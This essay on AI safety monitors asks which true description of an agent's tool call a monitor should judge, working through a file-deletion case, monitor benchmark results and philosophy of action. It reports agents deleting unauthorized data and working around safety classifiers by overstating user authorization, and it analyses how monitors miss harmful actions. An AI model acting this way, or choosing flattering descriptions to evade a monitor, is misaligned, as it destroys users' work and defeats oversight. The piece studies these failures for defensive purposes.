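# Deciding which description of an AI action a safety monitor should judge

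## One action, many true descriptions: the monitor's problem

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run shell commands, edit files, browse websites and send email. Agents now do much of this unattended, so developers often add a safety monitor, a program (usually another AI model) that judges the agent's actions and can block or report them. The monitor sees low-level events, such as a shell command or a click, but the people who write its policy think in terms of acts like destroying someone's data or leaking a secret. To apply the policy, the monitor must decide whether an event amounts to one of these acts, and the answer depends on which of the event's many true descriptions it judges.

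Suppose a build fails on a shared machine because the disk is full. A developer asks an agent to free space so the build can run. The agent finds a 40-gigabyte directory in a shared scratch area, deletes it and restarts the build, which succeeds. The directory held the only copy of a colleague's experimental results. The following descriptions of the agent's action are all true.

| What the agent did | What makes this true, besides the command | Likely verdict on this description alone |
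|---|---|---|
| Ran a delete command | Nothing | Allow |
| Removed a 40-gigabyte directory from a scratch area | The directory's size and location | Allow |
| Freed disk space so that the build could run | The request and the result | Allow; this was the task |
| Deleted files that another person had made | Who owned the files | Ask first |
| Deleted the only copy of a set of results | The lack of a backup | Block |
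| Destroyed a colleague's work | The contents, and what they meant to the colleague | Block |

Every row describes the same event, in which one command ran once and deleted a set of files. No row is a euphemism or an exaggeration, though "freed disk space" leaves out the colleague and "destroyed a colleague's work" leaves out the build.

The case has two relevant variants. In the informed variant, before deleting the directory, the agent opened a text file in it containing a note that these were final results with no other copy. The file contained no instruction against deleting them. In the uninformed variant, the agent checked only the directory's name and size. "Destroyed a colleague's work" is true in both variants, but "knowingly destroyed a colleague's work" is true only in the informed one. The uninformed variant can also be described unflatteringly, as "deleted a directory without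 checking what was in it".

Real cases come close to this. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol reports that a user authorized the deletion of three named virtual machines. The agent could not find those names, so it picked three other machines without asking, killed the processes running on them and force-removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine might be gone. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to tidy a directory of five files, and three deleted a file that held the only copy of a system's production credentials. Newer models may do this less. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions.

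Both variants also have real counterparts. In a July 2026 statement that Willison (2026) quotes, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux attributed a handful of unexpected file deletions to "an honest mistake" in which the model meant to set up a temporary directory but deleted the user's home directory instead. By contrast, Anthropic found that its model Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and its analyses of the model's internal workings indicate that the model is aware that it is transgressing as it acts.

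### The terms of monitoring

A tool call is one request by the agent to run a command or use a service. The deletion and the listing of directory sizes before it were both tool calls. The trajectory is the whole sequence of an agent's tool calls and their results in one task. *ToolSafe* (2026) formalizes a set-up in which the monitor receives a proposed action before it runs, together with the user's request, the earlier actions and their results, and the tool's specification if there is one, and returns a safety label. In the informed variant, this monitor's input includes the text file, but a monitor that receives only the delete command cannot tell the two variants apart.

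Authorization is what the user or owner has permitted the agent to do, not what the agent is able to do. It varies with the setting. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), on agents that operate phones, judges each decision against an explicit protocol that defines what the agent may do without asking again, because an action acceptable under one protocol may be unacceptable under another. In the disk case, the developer authorized the agent to free space but did not say how. It is also doubtful that the developer had the authority to let the agent delete a colleague's results.

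A morally loaded action type is a kind of act whose name already counts for or against it. "Destroy", "steal", "leak" and "deceive" are loaded, while "delete" is neutral. Policies are full of loaded types, but tool calls contain none. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, uses the term "semantic gap" for the distance between the level at which people express a policy and the level at which a system can enforce it. Ordinary computers narrow this gap with layers that each apply rules in their own vocabulary. The operating system controls which programs may write to which files, and the browser controls which websites get which cookies. An agent turns a user's sentence directly into tool calls, so no layer in between gives a word like "sensitive" or "harmful" a fixed meaning.

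*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of the monitor that approves or blocks its coding agent's actions, defines the false-negative rate as the share of dangerous actions that the monitor lets through and the false-positive rate as the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Evaluating a monitor requires both rates, because a monitor that blocks everything has a false-negative rate of zero but is useless.

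To calculate either rate, someone must first sort the actions into dangerous and harmless, which requires choosing a description of each one. A tester who labels the disk deletion "freed space as asked" will score an approval as correct, while one who labels it "destroyed a colleague's work" will score the same approval as a miss. This is a good reason to follow Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who ask in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* that anyone reporting miss rates also state the criterion behind the labels.

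### The problem in notation

Let an event *e* be one tool call carried out in its actual circumstances, so the same command run on two machines is two events. Let *D*(*e*) be the set of true descriptions of *e*, and let *P* be the set of descriptions that present an event as an act of a prohibited type. For the disk deletion, *D*(*e*) contains every description in the table and many others, and *P* contains at least "destroying another person's data".

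A cautious designer might block *e* whenever any member of *D*(*e*) is in *P*:

block *e* if *D*(*e*) ∩ *P* ≠ ∅

This rule never lets through an event that has a prohibited description, but *D*(*e*) is too large for the rule to be useful. Some true descriptions of an event are general because they leave out detail, and others include its consequences, an extension that philosophers call the accordion effect. Emptying a cache is "irreversibly erasing data on a shared machine". Starting a build on a busy server may be "holding up a colleague's work". A correct bug fix can turn out, two months later, to have been "causing an outage", because another program relied on the bug. Any policy broad enough to be useful will have prohibited types that cover all of these, so the false-positive rate approaches 100%. The monitor also could not apply the rule before the action runs, because some members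 of *D*(*e*) depend on what happens afterwards.

The opposite approach takes the agent's word for what it is doing. Let *a* be the agent's own description:

block *e* if *a* ∈ *P*

In the disk case, *a* is "freed disk space so that the build could run", and the monitor approves the deletion in both variants. This can happen even when the agent is honest, because agents, like people, tend to describe their actions by their goals, and very few tasks have a prohibited act as their goal. An agent that wanted approval could also choose from many true descriptions, since "ran a command" is true of every command. Its description may even be false, and so not in *D*(*e*). Anthropic caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These workarounds, together with even rarer cases of launching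 helper agents with permission checks switched off, made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. These cases are a reason not to let the agent's account decide the verdict, and Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from the auto-mode monitor altogether.

A workable rule picks out the subset *R*(*e*) of true descriptions that should count, and blocks the action when any of them is in *P*. The rule blocks too much if *R*(*e*) is all of *D*(*e*), and too little if *R*(*e*) contains only the agent's own description. The hard part is deciding what belongs in *R*(*e*), for instance whether it must include a harm very close to the agent's chosen means, as the loss of the results is to the deletion of the directory. Philosophers call the difficulty of drawing that line the closeness problem.

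People who build tests for agents and monitors have to fix *R*(*e*), and they do so in different ways. Yang and colleagues describe an action by its targets. It is out of scope unless every target it explicitly specifies belongs to a permitted set. On that definition, the colleague's loss and the developer's build are irrelevant, and all that matters is whether the directory was on the list. *MobileGrail* (2026), on monitors for phone agents, describes an action by its own effect. Preparatory steps are safe as long as they break no constraint themselves, the possible consequences of later actions do not count, and a violation is still a violation if the earlier state can be restored. So listing the scratch area would be safe, but the deletion would be a violation even if an administrator could recover the files.

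Qu and colleagues call an action overeager when it falls outside what the prompt explicitly or implicitly authorizes and either changes something or reads from a place declared sensitive in advance. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what the prompt implicitly authorizes. For example, a request to "free some space" may or may not authorize deleting a large directory that nobody had mentioned. A benchmark's builders can settle such cases when they write the answer key, but a deployed monitor has to judge them without one.

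### Three ways to get the verdict wrong

A monitor that wrongly approves the disk deletion can fail in three ways, and each needs a different fix. It may lack facts, because its input doesn't show who owns the directory or whether a copy exists. It may have the facts but choose the wrong description, treating the call as routine cleanup even though its input includes the text file. Or it may correctly describe the deletion as destroying the only copy of someone else's results, but apply the wrong rule, such as one that permits any deletion in a scratch area.

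An auditor can tell these failures apart by changing the monitor's input and running it again. If adding the facts about the directory changes the verdict, the monitor was missing those facts. If the verdict changes only when the auditor spells out that the call destroys a colleague's only copy, the monitor had the facts but misdescribed the action. If the monitor accepts that description and still approves the call, the rule is at fault.

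Yang and colleagues ran something close to this experiment. They recorded the actions that three coding agents proposed on tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files, then had monitors judge the same actions again under different conditions. Adding facts did not help at first. Pooled over ten model settings, monitors approved 58% of out-of-scope actions with their normal input, 62% when they also received the results of earlier tool calls, and 59% when they received each target's owner and status as well. This was because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool result. For example, knowing that a file belongs to someone else does not show that deleting it is out of scope unless a rule limits the agent to the user's own files.

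When the researchers added a statement of the permitted scope to each request, the miss rate fell to 9%. The extra facts now helped too, lowering it to 2% and then 1%. Missing facts had the clearest effect on commands that cancel a job by its number, because the number doesn't show who owns the job. Monitors given the scope statement missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of stating the scope, because the researchers derived the statements from the answer key and real users would write vaguer ones.

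The monitor in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made another rule error even when the scope was completely stated. It recognized that some actions were unauthorized but let the small stakes outweigh that. The monitor rates how well the request authorizes an action and, separately, how risky the action is. In one run, it correctly rated authorization as low for 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions, but then approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk. Its stated reasons mentioned reversibility or limited scale in 15 of those 16 cases.

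It is harder to isolate cases where a monitor has the facts but misdescribes the action. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 pairs of cases with the same task and the same tool call, differing in one fact that made the call safe or unsafe. That fact was always in the model's input. When asked for a verdict, GLM-4.7-Flash blocked 0.6% of the safe cases and only 59.4% of the unsafe ones, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash blocked 0.4% and 53.3%. Missing facts cannot explain why the models approved unsafe calls, but the design does not show whether they misdescribed the act or misapplied a rule.

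In the six models tested, the blocking rate rose by 84 to 95 percentage points between the safe and the unsafe version when the changed fact was an explicit rule for or against the operation. The rise was only 31 to 47 points when the changed fact was whether a destination, purpose or audience lay within the agreed boundary. A plausible reading is that models do well when a rule nearly specifies the act, and much worse when they must work out what the act amounts to.

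Missing facts and missing rules need different fixes. A monitor can look up who owns a directory, but somebody has to decide whether ownership matters and write that down. The line between facts and rules is not perfectly sharp, since what a user would have permitted is also a fact about that user.

### What different kinds of evidence can contribute

Philosophers have proposed limits on *R*(*e*) and given counterexamples to the simpler ones. Formal models turn such limits into definitions precise enough to compute, which exposes anything the prose left vague. Courts have had to choose descriptions with money or liberty at stake, while one side argued for a broad account of the harm and the other for a narrow one, so their decisions show which tests the parties could manipulate. Experiments on how people describe actions provide evidence of what a policy's author probably meant by "destroy"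 or "steal".

Controlled tests of monitors can hold a command fixed while changing one fact or phrase. This is the best way to locate an error, but it can't show how often the situation comes up. Measuring that requires data from monitors in use, where dangerous cases are scarce. Anthropic measured wrongful blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, but it had only 52 real overeager actions that the monitor should have stopped.

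## Philosophical arguments on how far an action description can stretch

Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about how an action relates to its many descriptions. Much of the argument starts from an example in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man moves his arm up and down on a pump handle. In doing so he operates the pump, fills the water tank of a house and, because someone has poisoned the source, poisons the people who live there.

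Anscombe would determine which of these things the man does intentionally by asking him why he is doing each one, in the sense of "why" that calls for a reason. He can answer "Why are you operating the pump?" by saying that he wants to fill the tank. If he doesn't know about the poison, he can answer "Why are you poisoning them?" only by saying that he wasn't aware of doing so. His action is therefore intentional under some descriptions and not under others. Likewise, in the uninformed variant of the disk case, the agent intentionally deleted a directory but did not intentionally delete the only copy of the results. In the informed variant, the agent cannot say it was unaware that it was deleting the only copy.

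Anscombe also pointed out that more facts must hold for the longer descriptions to be true. Moving an arm counts as operating a pump only if the hand is on a working handle. It counts as poisoning a household only if much else is also true, including that the water is poisoned and the household drinks it.

### One action or many

The American philosopher Donald Davidson held that all such descriptions pick out a single event. In his best-known example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. On Davidson's view the man did one thing, which has four descriptions. Part of the argument is logical. Davidson would write "the agent deleted the directory in the scratch area at noon" as a claim that a certain event *e* took place:

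∃*e* (Deleted(agent, directory, *e*) ∧ In(scratch area, *e*) ∧ At(noon, *e*))

Dropping any of the three conditions from the longer description leaves a true sentence, so "the agent deleted the directory" follows from it. Every detailed truth about an event entails vaguer ones, down to "the agent did something", so a description can be true and still say too little. Nobody can deduce a longer description from a shorter one without extra facts.

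Alvin Goldman objected in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970) that operating the pump and filling the tank must be two acts. The man fills the tank by operating the pump, but he does not operate the pump by filling the tank, and nobody does a thing by doing that very thing. For Goldman, an act is one person's exemplifying one type of act at one time, so a person performs as many acts as the types he exemplifies. A defender of Davidson can answer that "by" orders descriptions rather than events, since it tells a listener how someone did something.

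Goldman drew the acts as an act tree, with the simplest act at the base and lines leading up to the acts it generates. He distinguished four kinds of generation. In causal generation, the lower act has an effect, as when flipping a switch turns on a light. In conventional generation, a rule gives the act a new status, as when a driver signals a turn by putting an arm out of the window. Simple generation needs only the right circumstances, so someone who jumps six feet three inches outjumps George if George has jumped six feet. Augmentation adds a detail about how the agent acted, for example that someone who sang did so loudly. The word "by" does not fit augmentation, since nobody sings by singing loudly, so Goldman used a broader relation to cover it.

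The disk deletion contains examples of all four:

| Lower act | Higher act | Kind of generation | What makes the link hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the delete command | Removed the directory | Causal | The command took effect |
| Removed the directory | Freed 40 gigabytes | Causal | The system recovered the space |
| Freed 40 gigabytes | Did what the developer asked | Simple | The developer had asked for space |
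| Removed the directory | Deleted another person's files | Simple | A colleague had made them |
| Deleted another person's files | Broke the machine's rules | Conventional | A rule against it, if the machine has one |
| Deleted another person's files | Destroyed a colleague's results | Simple | The files were results, and no copy existed |
| Removed the directory | Removed it without looking inside | Augmentation | The agent checked only the name and size (uninformed variant) |

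The tree has two branches from the removal of the directory, one leading to fulfilling the developer's request and the other to causing the colleague's loss. The harmful description is true even though the helpful one is too, so a monitor that follows only the helpful branch will miss the harm.

A monitor's designer can ignore the dispute about how to count acts. Carl Ginet, who worked out a compromise between the two views, conceded in 1990 that no other significant question in the philosophy of action depends on it. The rule that blocks an event when *R*(*e*) contains a prohibited description works equally well if the members of *R*(*e*) are separate acts. The only precaution is to calculate error rates per tool call, because on Goldman's count a single bad deletion also adds several harmless acts to the total, which would make the false-positive rate look lower than it is.

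The designer can also ignore a related puzzle about when an action ends. If a sniper shoots a president who dies a week later, Davidson's view implies that the killing ended when the shooting did, while Judith Thomson held that it lasted until the death. A monitor that rules on a command before it runs has to rely on expected effects whichever view is right.

Each link in the tree rests on a fact that a monitor can look up or fail to look up, such as who made the files. Permission, like intention, also attaches to descriptions. O'Neill (2004), in *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions*, observes that people consent to an action under some descriptions and not others. So a developer who authorized the agent to free space did not thereby authorize it to destroy the results, even if freeing the space and destroying the results were one event, as Davidson would hold.

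### The accordion effect

In a 1965 essay, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg named this stretching of descriptions the accordion effect. In his example, Jones opens a door and frightens Smith, who is on the other side, so badly that Smith has a heart attack and dies. One can say that Jones opened the door and thereby caused Smith to take fright. Because English has verbs for causing fright and causing death, one can also say that Jones startled Smith, or that Jones killed Smith. Each step replaces "A did X and thereby caused Y" with a single verb that includes Y. Squeezing the description reverses these steps until only a simple act is left, such as moving a hand, which Jones does not do by doing anything else.

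Feinberg allowed two exceptions. The first is when the language has no suitable verb. For example, a driver who runs a red light may cause an accident, but there is no verb "to accident". The second is when the effect is another person's action, because causing someone to move his finger is not the same as moving it yourself.

Davidson's version doesn't need the special verb. It holds that "an agent causes what his actions cause", so the driver caused the accident. Michael Bratman compared the two versions in 2006 and found Feinberg's dependence on vocabulary artificial, because it counts "Jones killed Smith" as an instance of the accordion effect but not "Jones caused Smith's death".

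Fockner (2013), in *What is the accordion effect?*, replied that Feinberg was playing the accordion backwards. Feinberg wanted to show that ordinary action sentences ascribe responsibility, so he unpacked verbs like "kill" to reveal the causal claim inside. "Caused Smith's death" already states its causal claim, so there is nothing to unpack. This convincingly explains why Feinberg wanted the exceptions, but it does not make his forward redescriptions safe, and Fockner grants that Feinberg's examples include those too.

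The difference between the two versions affects how a policy should be worded. A policy against "deleting" shared files depends on its verb, as Feinberg's version does, so it is unclear whether the policy covers shortening a retention period so that the system later purges the files. A policy against "causing the loss of" shared files clearly covers that case, but it has no natural limit on how remote a cause it covers. A monitor can also apply Feinberg's version backward, unpacking "destroyed" into an act, a loss and a causal link between them, then checking each one.

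### Limits on stretching

The forward accordion produces some false descriptions. Miller's 1975 dissertation on act descriptions, *Intentions and Consequences*, takes several examples from the philosopher John Atwell. In one, Jenkins praises Murphy's work to the head of the corporation and so causes Murphy's promotion, but Jenkins does not promote Murphy, because he lacks the authority. In another, Jones threatens Smith until Smith breaks a window, but Jones does not break the window.

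Ruth Macklin proposed an "intervening agent" principle, under which a consequence can serve as a name for A's action only if it could logically be A's action. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré similarly held that a later voluntary choice can interrupt causal responsibility. Macklin's principle rules out some verbs but not others, and a verb that remains may be equally damning. A man whose cruelty leads his wife to kill herself cannot have committed her suicide, but, as Miller notes, he may have driven her to it. People say that a king built a palace although he never laid a stone. Likewise, an AI agent that tells a helper agent to delete a directory may not have deleted it, but it has had it deleted.

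Other stretched descriptions are true but misleading. The philosopher Eric D'Arcy proposed a test for these in *Human Acts* (1963). An act may be named after a consequence if an informed observer would expect that kind of consequence from that kind of act. A passenger who chats to a bus driver has therefore distracted the driver, even if the passenger didn't mean to. But Jones, who opened a door, should not be described as having killed Smith, because no one would expect opening a door to cause a death.

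The weakness of this test is that the act must be described before the test can be applied. Death is an unlikely result of "opening a door" but a much likelier one of "bursting in on a man with a weak heart", and both descriptions could be true of what Jones did. In the informed variant of the disk case, nobody would expect "removing a scratch directory" to destroy a colleague's irreplaceable results, but anyone would expect "removing a directory that contained a note saying there was no other copy" to do so.

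Miller also considers the agent's intention. He argues that a morally neutral act can be described by a bad consequence if the agent intended or could have anticipated it, but by a good consequence only if the agent intended it. We therefore cannot say without qualification that someone who switches on a light and happens to scare off a burglar prevented a burglary. In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Anscombe (1958) defended a similar asymmetry, holding that people are responsible for the bad consequences of their bad actions but get no credit for the good ones. A monitor could reasonably adopt this asymmetry, since otherwise a lucky benefit could offset a careless deletion.

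The disk case shows that Miller's conditions are not a complete test. If we start from "removed a directory", which is neutral, the conditions allow "helped the developer" as a name for what the agent did, because the agent intended to help. If we start from "deleted a colleague's only copy", which is wrong on its face, that name is ruled out, because Miller does not let an act of that kind take the name of a good consequence. Both descriptions are true of the same event, so the answer depends on which one we start from. Always starting from the worst true description would avoid this problem, but it would bring back the rule that blocks nearly everything.

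### Limits on squeezing and leaving out

D'Arcy's more important rule is that some kinds of act are so significant for human life that, except in special contexts, a description may not replace their names with the name of a consequence that doesn't reveal them. His examples include killing, maiming, deceiving, betraying a friend, breaking a confidence, and stealing or destroying something that its owner regards as precious.

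The rule is clearest in a case that Miller takes from the philosopher J. J. C. Smart. A white mob in a southern American town is about to lynch five Black men chosen at random. To prevent this, the sheriff frames one innocent man and has him executed. D'Arcy supposes that the sheriff carries out the execution himself, and lists twelve descriptions of what he did, running from "He tensed his forefinger" through "He killed a man" to "He saved four lives". All are true, but the last hides the killing, so the rule excludes it as an account of the act but allows "He saved four lives by killing an innocent man".

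D'Arcy claimed that a judge must know about any act on his list before reaching a sound verdict, not that every such act is wrong. Separating what a description must include from whether the act is wrong suits a monitor well. In the disk case, "freed disk space" fails the rule because it hides the destruction of something precious to its owner, but the rule doesn't settle whether the destruction was justified.

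Joseph Margolis objected that the list depends on a society's values. In a society where murder was the only way to succeed to the throne, people might properly describe a killing as "establishing a title". Miller answers that this shows only that our concepts could change, which is true of every concept. That answer is good enough for a policy, because the people who write it have to decide what matters to them anyway. They still need a way to find out what other people regard as precious, and a directory's name seldom shows whether its contents are precious to someone.

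The list is also too broad in places. It includes endangering one's own life, but "the firefighter put out the fire" does not mislead anyone by omitting the danger. D'Arcy could call this a special context, because listeners already know that firefighting is dangerous. Miller explains the case more directly. He considers a true description defective when it leads its audience to believe something false, and he assumes that the audience does not know the circumstances. "He saved four lives" would mislead a stranger but not the sheriff's accomplices. A monitor is usually in the stranger's position, because it knows less about the circumstances than the agent does.

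D'Arcy's rule also fails to exclude descriptions that are too narrow. "He tensed his forefinger" does not hide the killing behind a consequence, because it mentions no consequence. D'Arcy agreed that one should normally go on to say "He shot a man", but Miller points out that this does not follow from the rule. *Consequences and Privileged Act Descriptions* (1985), another dissertation, offers a test that does exclude such descriptions, which is that an action should go by the description that explains its consequence. "John shot Mary's husband" explains why Mary became a widow, whereas "John tensed his finger" does not. By the same test, "ran a delete command" gives too little detail to explain why a colleague lost months of work.

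That test also has a counterexample, because an action has many consequences and each may favour a different description. "Freed disk space" explains very well why the build succeeded. The test gives a definite answer only after someone has chosen which consequence to explain. If a policy lists the losses it is meant to prevent, a monitor can use a description that would explain such a loss. Without that list, whoever applies the test can determine the description by choosing the consequence.

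### The problem of relevant descriptions

Each of these limits can be applied only after someone has decided what to describe or explain. Anscombe saw the same gap in the most influential modern theories of ethics, including Immanuel Kant's. Kant tests a maxim, the principle on which a person acts, by whether that person could will everyone to act on it. Anscombe called this test "useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description". Kant treated a lie as just a lie and did not consider that "a lie in such-and-such circumstances" might be the relevant description.

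Whether the disk deletion passes also depends on how it is described. Everyone could act on the maxim "when a disk is full, I will remove large scratch directories". If everyone acted on "when a disk is full, I will destroy other people's only copies", nobody would store results on a shared machine, and there would soon be no such copies to destroy. Anscombe raised the same objection to John Stuart Mill's utilitarian rules, since almost any action that falls under one rule can be redescribed to fall under several others.

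A Kantian can answer that the test applies only to the maxim on which the person really acts, and that this maxim determines the description. A monitor that followed this answer would judge an agent by the agent's own conception of the task, so it would pass an agent that thought only about freeing space. Barbara Herman proposes instead that people learn "rules of moral salience" in childhood, which help them notice the features of a situation that call for moral thought. O'Neill asks how we can know that these rules pick out the right features. She also suspects that if they did, Kant's test would add little.

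Her own reply is the strongest. She points out that the objection applies to any ethics that judges acts under descriptions, including the prohibitions that Anscombe herself defended. She also argues that Kantian principles are mainly for people deciding what to do, who must find an act that satisfies their principles rather than classify a finished one. *Reflections of Reason* (2023), an article on Kant, likewise describes practical judgement as beginning with a principle and aiming at something that does not yet exist.

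Several principles apply at once, which narrows an agent's options. In O'Neill's example, a shopper deciding whether to buy margarine has to consider the budget, a spouse's tastes and the rule against stealing. An agent that needs disk space could likewise look for a way to get it that respects other people's work, such as asking the colleague or moving the files elsewhere. It would not need to decide which description of a deletion was relevant.

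This reply helps the agent much more than the monitor. O'Neill calls interpreting a situation already given "essentially third-personal", a task for spectators, and a monitor is a spectator. Even when it acts before the command runs, it is classifying a complete proposal made by something else. The reply may not fully solve the agent's problem either. A review of O'Neill's collection *From Principles to Practice* finds it unclear how "enacting" a principle differs from applying one. The reviewer adds that people often decide what to do by imagining how a proposed act would look to an onlooker, which brings back the problem of choosing a description.

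One part of O'Neill's reply does carry over to monitors. If several principles apply at once, nobody has to find the single correct description of an act. A monitor can check the deletion against "destroying another person's data" and separately against "exceeding what the user authorized", using the facts relevant to each.

The monitor still needs a way to identify those facts, and a list of prohibited types does not provide one. In the notation of the previous section, the list supplies *P*, the prohibited descriptions, while Anscombe's objection concerns *R*(*e*), the descriptions that the monitor compares with them. Adding entries enlarges *P* but does not determine what belongs in *R*(*e*). Defining "destroying" as "removing data that nobody can recover" helps a little, but the monitor must then decide whether a cached file counts as data and whether an expensive repeat of the experiment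 counts as recovery.

Anscombe thought that the facts still limit which descriptions apply. If she orders potatoes and the grocer delivers them with a bill, she owes him money. She called the ordering and the delivery "brute" relative to the debt, meaning that in normal circumstances they are enough to establish it. Exceptional circumstances can always defeat the inference, and nobody can list them all in advance. In the disk case, the facts that the AI removed the files, that a colleague had written them and that no copy existed are brute relative to "destroyed a colleague's results". The description would be wrong if the files were dummy data that the colleague had put there to test the clean-up.

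Anscombe also thought that some cases leave no room for argument. It is unjust for a court to punish a man for something he is known not to have done, and good consequences do not change that description. Reasoning about particular cases may stretch a concept at its edge without overturning the clear cases at its centre. For cases in between, she could offer only "what's reasonable", which she admitted is not a rule. A policy can use this structure by stating the facts that normally make an act destructive, with clear examples and a few exceptions.

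### Where a choice of description can fail

The simplest failure is a description that stops too early. "Ran a delete command" is true, so checking its accuracy will not expose the problem. In the job cancellations that Yang and colleagues tested, a monitor could get from "cancelled a job" to "cancelled someone else's job" only with the owner's identity. A monitor can guard against stopping early by starting with each prohibited type of action, identifying the facts that would make an action count as that type, and checking whether it has those facts.

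A description can also extend too far into an action's consequences. If it extends to a distant harm, the monitor blocks a sound bug fix as "causing an outage". If it extends to a benefit, "got the build working" omits the deletion and the monitor approves it. Tests based on anticipation and intervening agents limit the first error but do little about the second, since anyone would have anticipated a working build. Preventing the second error requires a rule like D'Arcy's, which keeps the harmful act in the description however good the result. A policy that adopted only the limits on remote harm would therefore make a monitor more lenient without making it more accurate.

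Act trees fail worst when several steps or agents share one act, because each tree grows from a single base. For example, one agent might move the colleague's directory into a temporary folder to tidy the scratch area, and a second agent might later empty that folder as routine housekeeping. The loss appears in the second agent's tree, where it looks like an accident. The first agent could have read the note about the missing copy, but its step destroyed nothing. Macklin's principle would keep the loss out of the first agent's tree. A benchmark rule like *MobileGrail*'s, which treats preparatory steps as safe unless they break a constraint themselves, could also judge the move safe.

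Criminal law has rules for combining the parts when people divide a crime between them. To do the same, a monitor would need a tree whose base includes the whole trajectory, and sometimes the trajectories of several agents. A wider base lets the tree reach more distant effects, so a monitor that combines steps needs stricter limits on how far a description can stretch than one that judges each call alone.

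## Philosophical arguments on harms too close to the means to be side effects

In the informed variant of the disk case, the agent had read that no other copy of the results existed. It could still say that it was only trying to free space and that the loss was a side effect. The main philosophical test for this defence is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm intended as a means or an end is harder to justify than equal harm merely foreseen. Philosophers usually illustrate it with two bomber pilots. A terror bomber kills civilians to frighten an enemy government into surrendering. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the blast will kill just as many civilians nearby. Many people think only the tactical bomber could be justified.

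The doctrine goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that killing an attacker can be lawful if the defender intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a widely used version by Joseph Mangan from 1949, which allows an action with a good and a bad effect provided that it meets four conditions:

1. The action in itself is good or at least neutral.
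2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. The reason for accepting the bad effect is serious enough.

All four conditions depend on how someone describes the action. Noia (2017), in *The Principle of Double Effect within Catholic Moral Theology*, calls this the "redescription problem" and traces it to the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. A doctor who gives a lethal dose of morphine may be described as "administering morphine intravenously" or "killing the patient", and only the first description meets condition 1. Likewise, an AI's deletion of files meets it if described as "removed a scratch directory" but not as "destroyed a colleague's results". Noia largely concedes the problem for the doctrine alone, but replies that Catholic theologians use it within a wider body of moral teaching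 that supplies the missing judgements. A safety monitor can get those judgements only from its policy.

Classifying a harm as a side effect does not make it permissible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a doctor may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine just because she intends only to relieve the pain. Plausible versions of the doctrine also require the agent to minimize the harm and consider less harmful alternatives. In the disk case, the agent could have asked the colleague or moved the files, so the deletion probably fails condition 4 whether the loss is a means or a side effect. The classification matters more when the benefit is large. If the full disk were about to shut down a hospital's records, losing the results might be acceptable as a side effect but much harder to justify as a means.

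### The potholers and the bomber

Philippa Foot gave the classic statement of the closeness problem by showing how easily someone could abuse conditions 2 and 3. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) quotes her story at length. A fat man gets stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping a party of potholers behind him as flood water rises. His head is outside, so he would survive the flood. Suppose the potholers use a stick of dynamite on him and then say that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought that defenders of the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse, but would have considerable difficulty saying where to draw the line. If anything very close to what people literally aim at counts as part of their aim, defenders need a criterion of closeness.

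In 1981, Jonathan Bennett extended the problem to the terror bomber, who needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends. The plan would have worked just as well if they had all been hiding in deep shelters without their government's knowledge. So the bomber can apparently say that the deaths were a side effect of making them seem dead.

FitzPatrick (2006) argues in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"* that a bomber who claims to intend only that civilians seem dead has mistaken a means for a side effect, because killing them is how he makes them seem dead. He would welcome a miracle in which they were only knocked unconscious, which shows that their deaths were not his ultimate goal, but he still chose their deaths as the way to reach it.

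The bomber has a better excuse. He can say that his means was to hit people with explosives hard enough to put them in a state that looks like death, and that their deaths were a further effect. The potholers are in this position from the start, since their means is blowing the man up, and his death results from that. The same is true of the agent in the disk case, whose means of freeing space was removing files, with a colleague's loss of results coming as an effect of the removal.

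In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, McMahan (1994) calls the view of intention behind these excuses the narrow conception. On this view, people intend an effect only under the descriptions that move them to pursue it, which may include only what they believe is minimally necessary for their goal. Hardly any goal strictly requires that somebody be dead or injured, so the doctrine would condemn hardly anything. The problem is worse for software agents, because a task may require free space, a tidy directory or a passing test, but almost never that somebody lose something. A monitor that used the narrow conception to decide what belongs in *R*(*e*) would therefore miss nearly all destructive shortcuts.

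### Counting only what is in the plan

Some defenders of the doctrine accept the narrow conception. The best-known are Germain Grisez, Joseph Boyle and John Finnis. *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Moschella 2023) sets out and defends their view. On this view, to choose is to adopt a proposal that contains an end and the means one thinks necessary for it. Everything else lies outside the intention, even an effect that is certain and causally inseparable from the means. For example, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades intends to absorb the shrapnel with his body but does not intend to die. Criminal law is stricter about results that an actor knows to be virtually certain.

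Moschella gives two main reasons for drawing the line there. The first is that people shape their characters by what they choose, because choosing something means treating it as good, while what they merely accept does not shape them in the same way. The second is that every choice sacrifices something, so nobody could obey an absolute ban on all foreseen damage to good things. Someone who spends an evening writing a paper, for example, gives up that time with friends.

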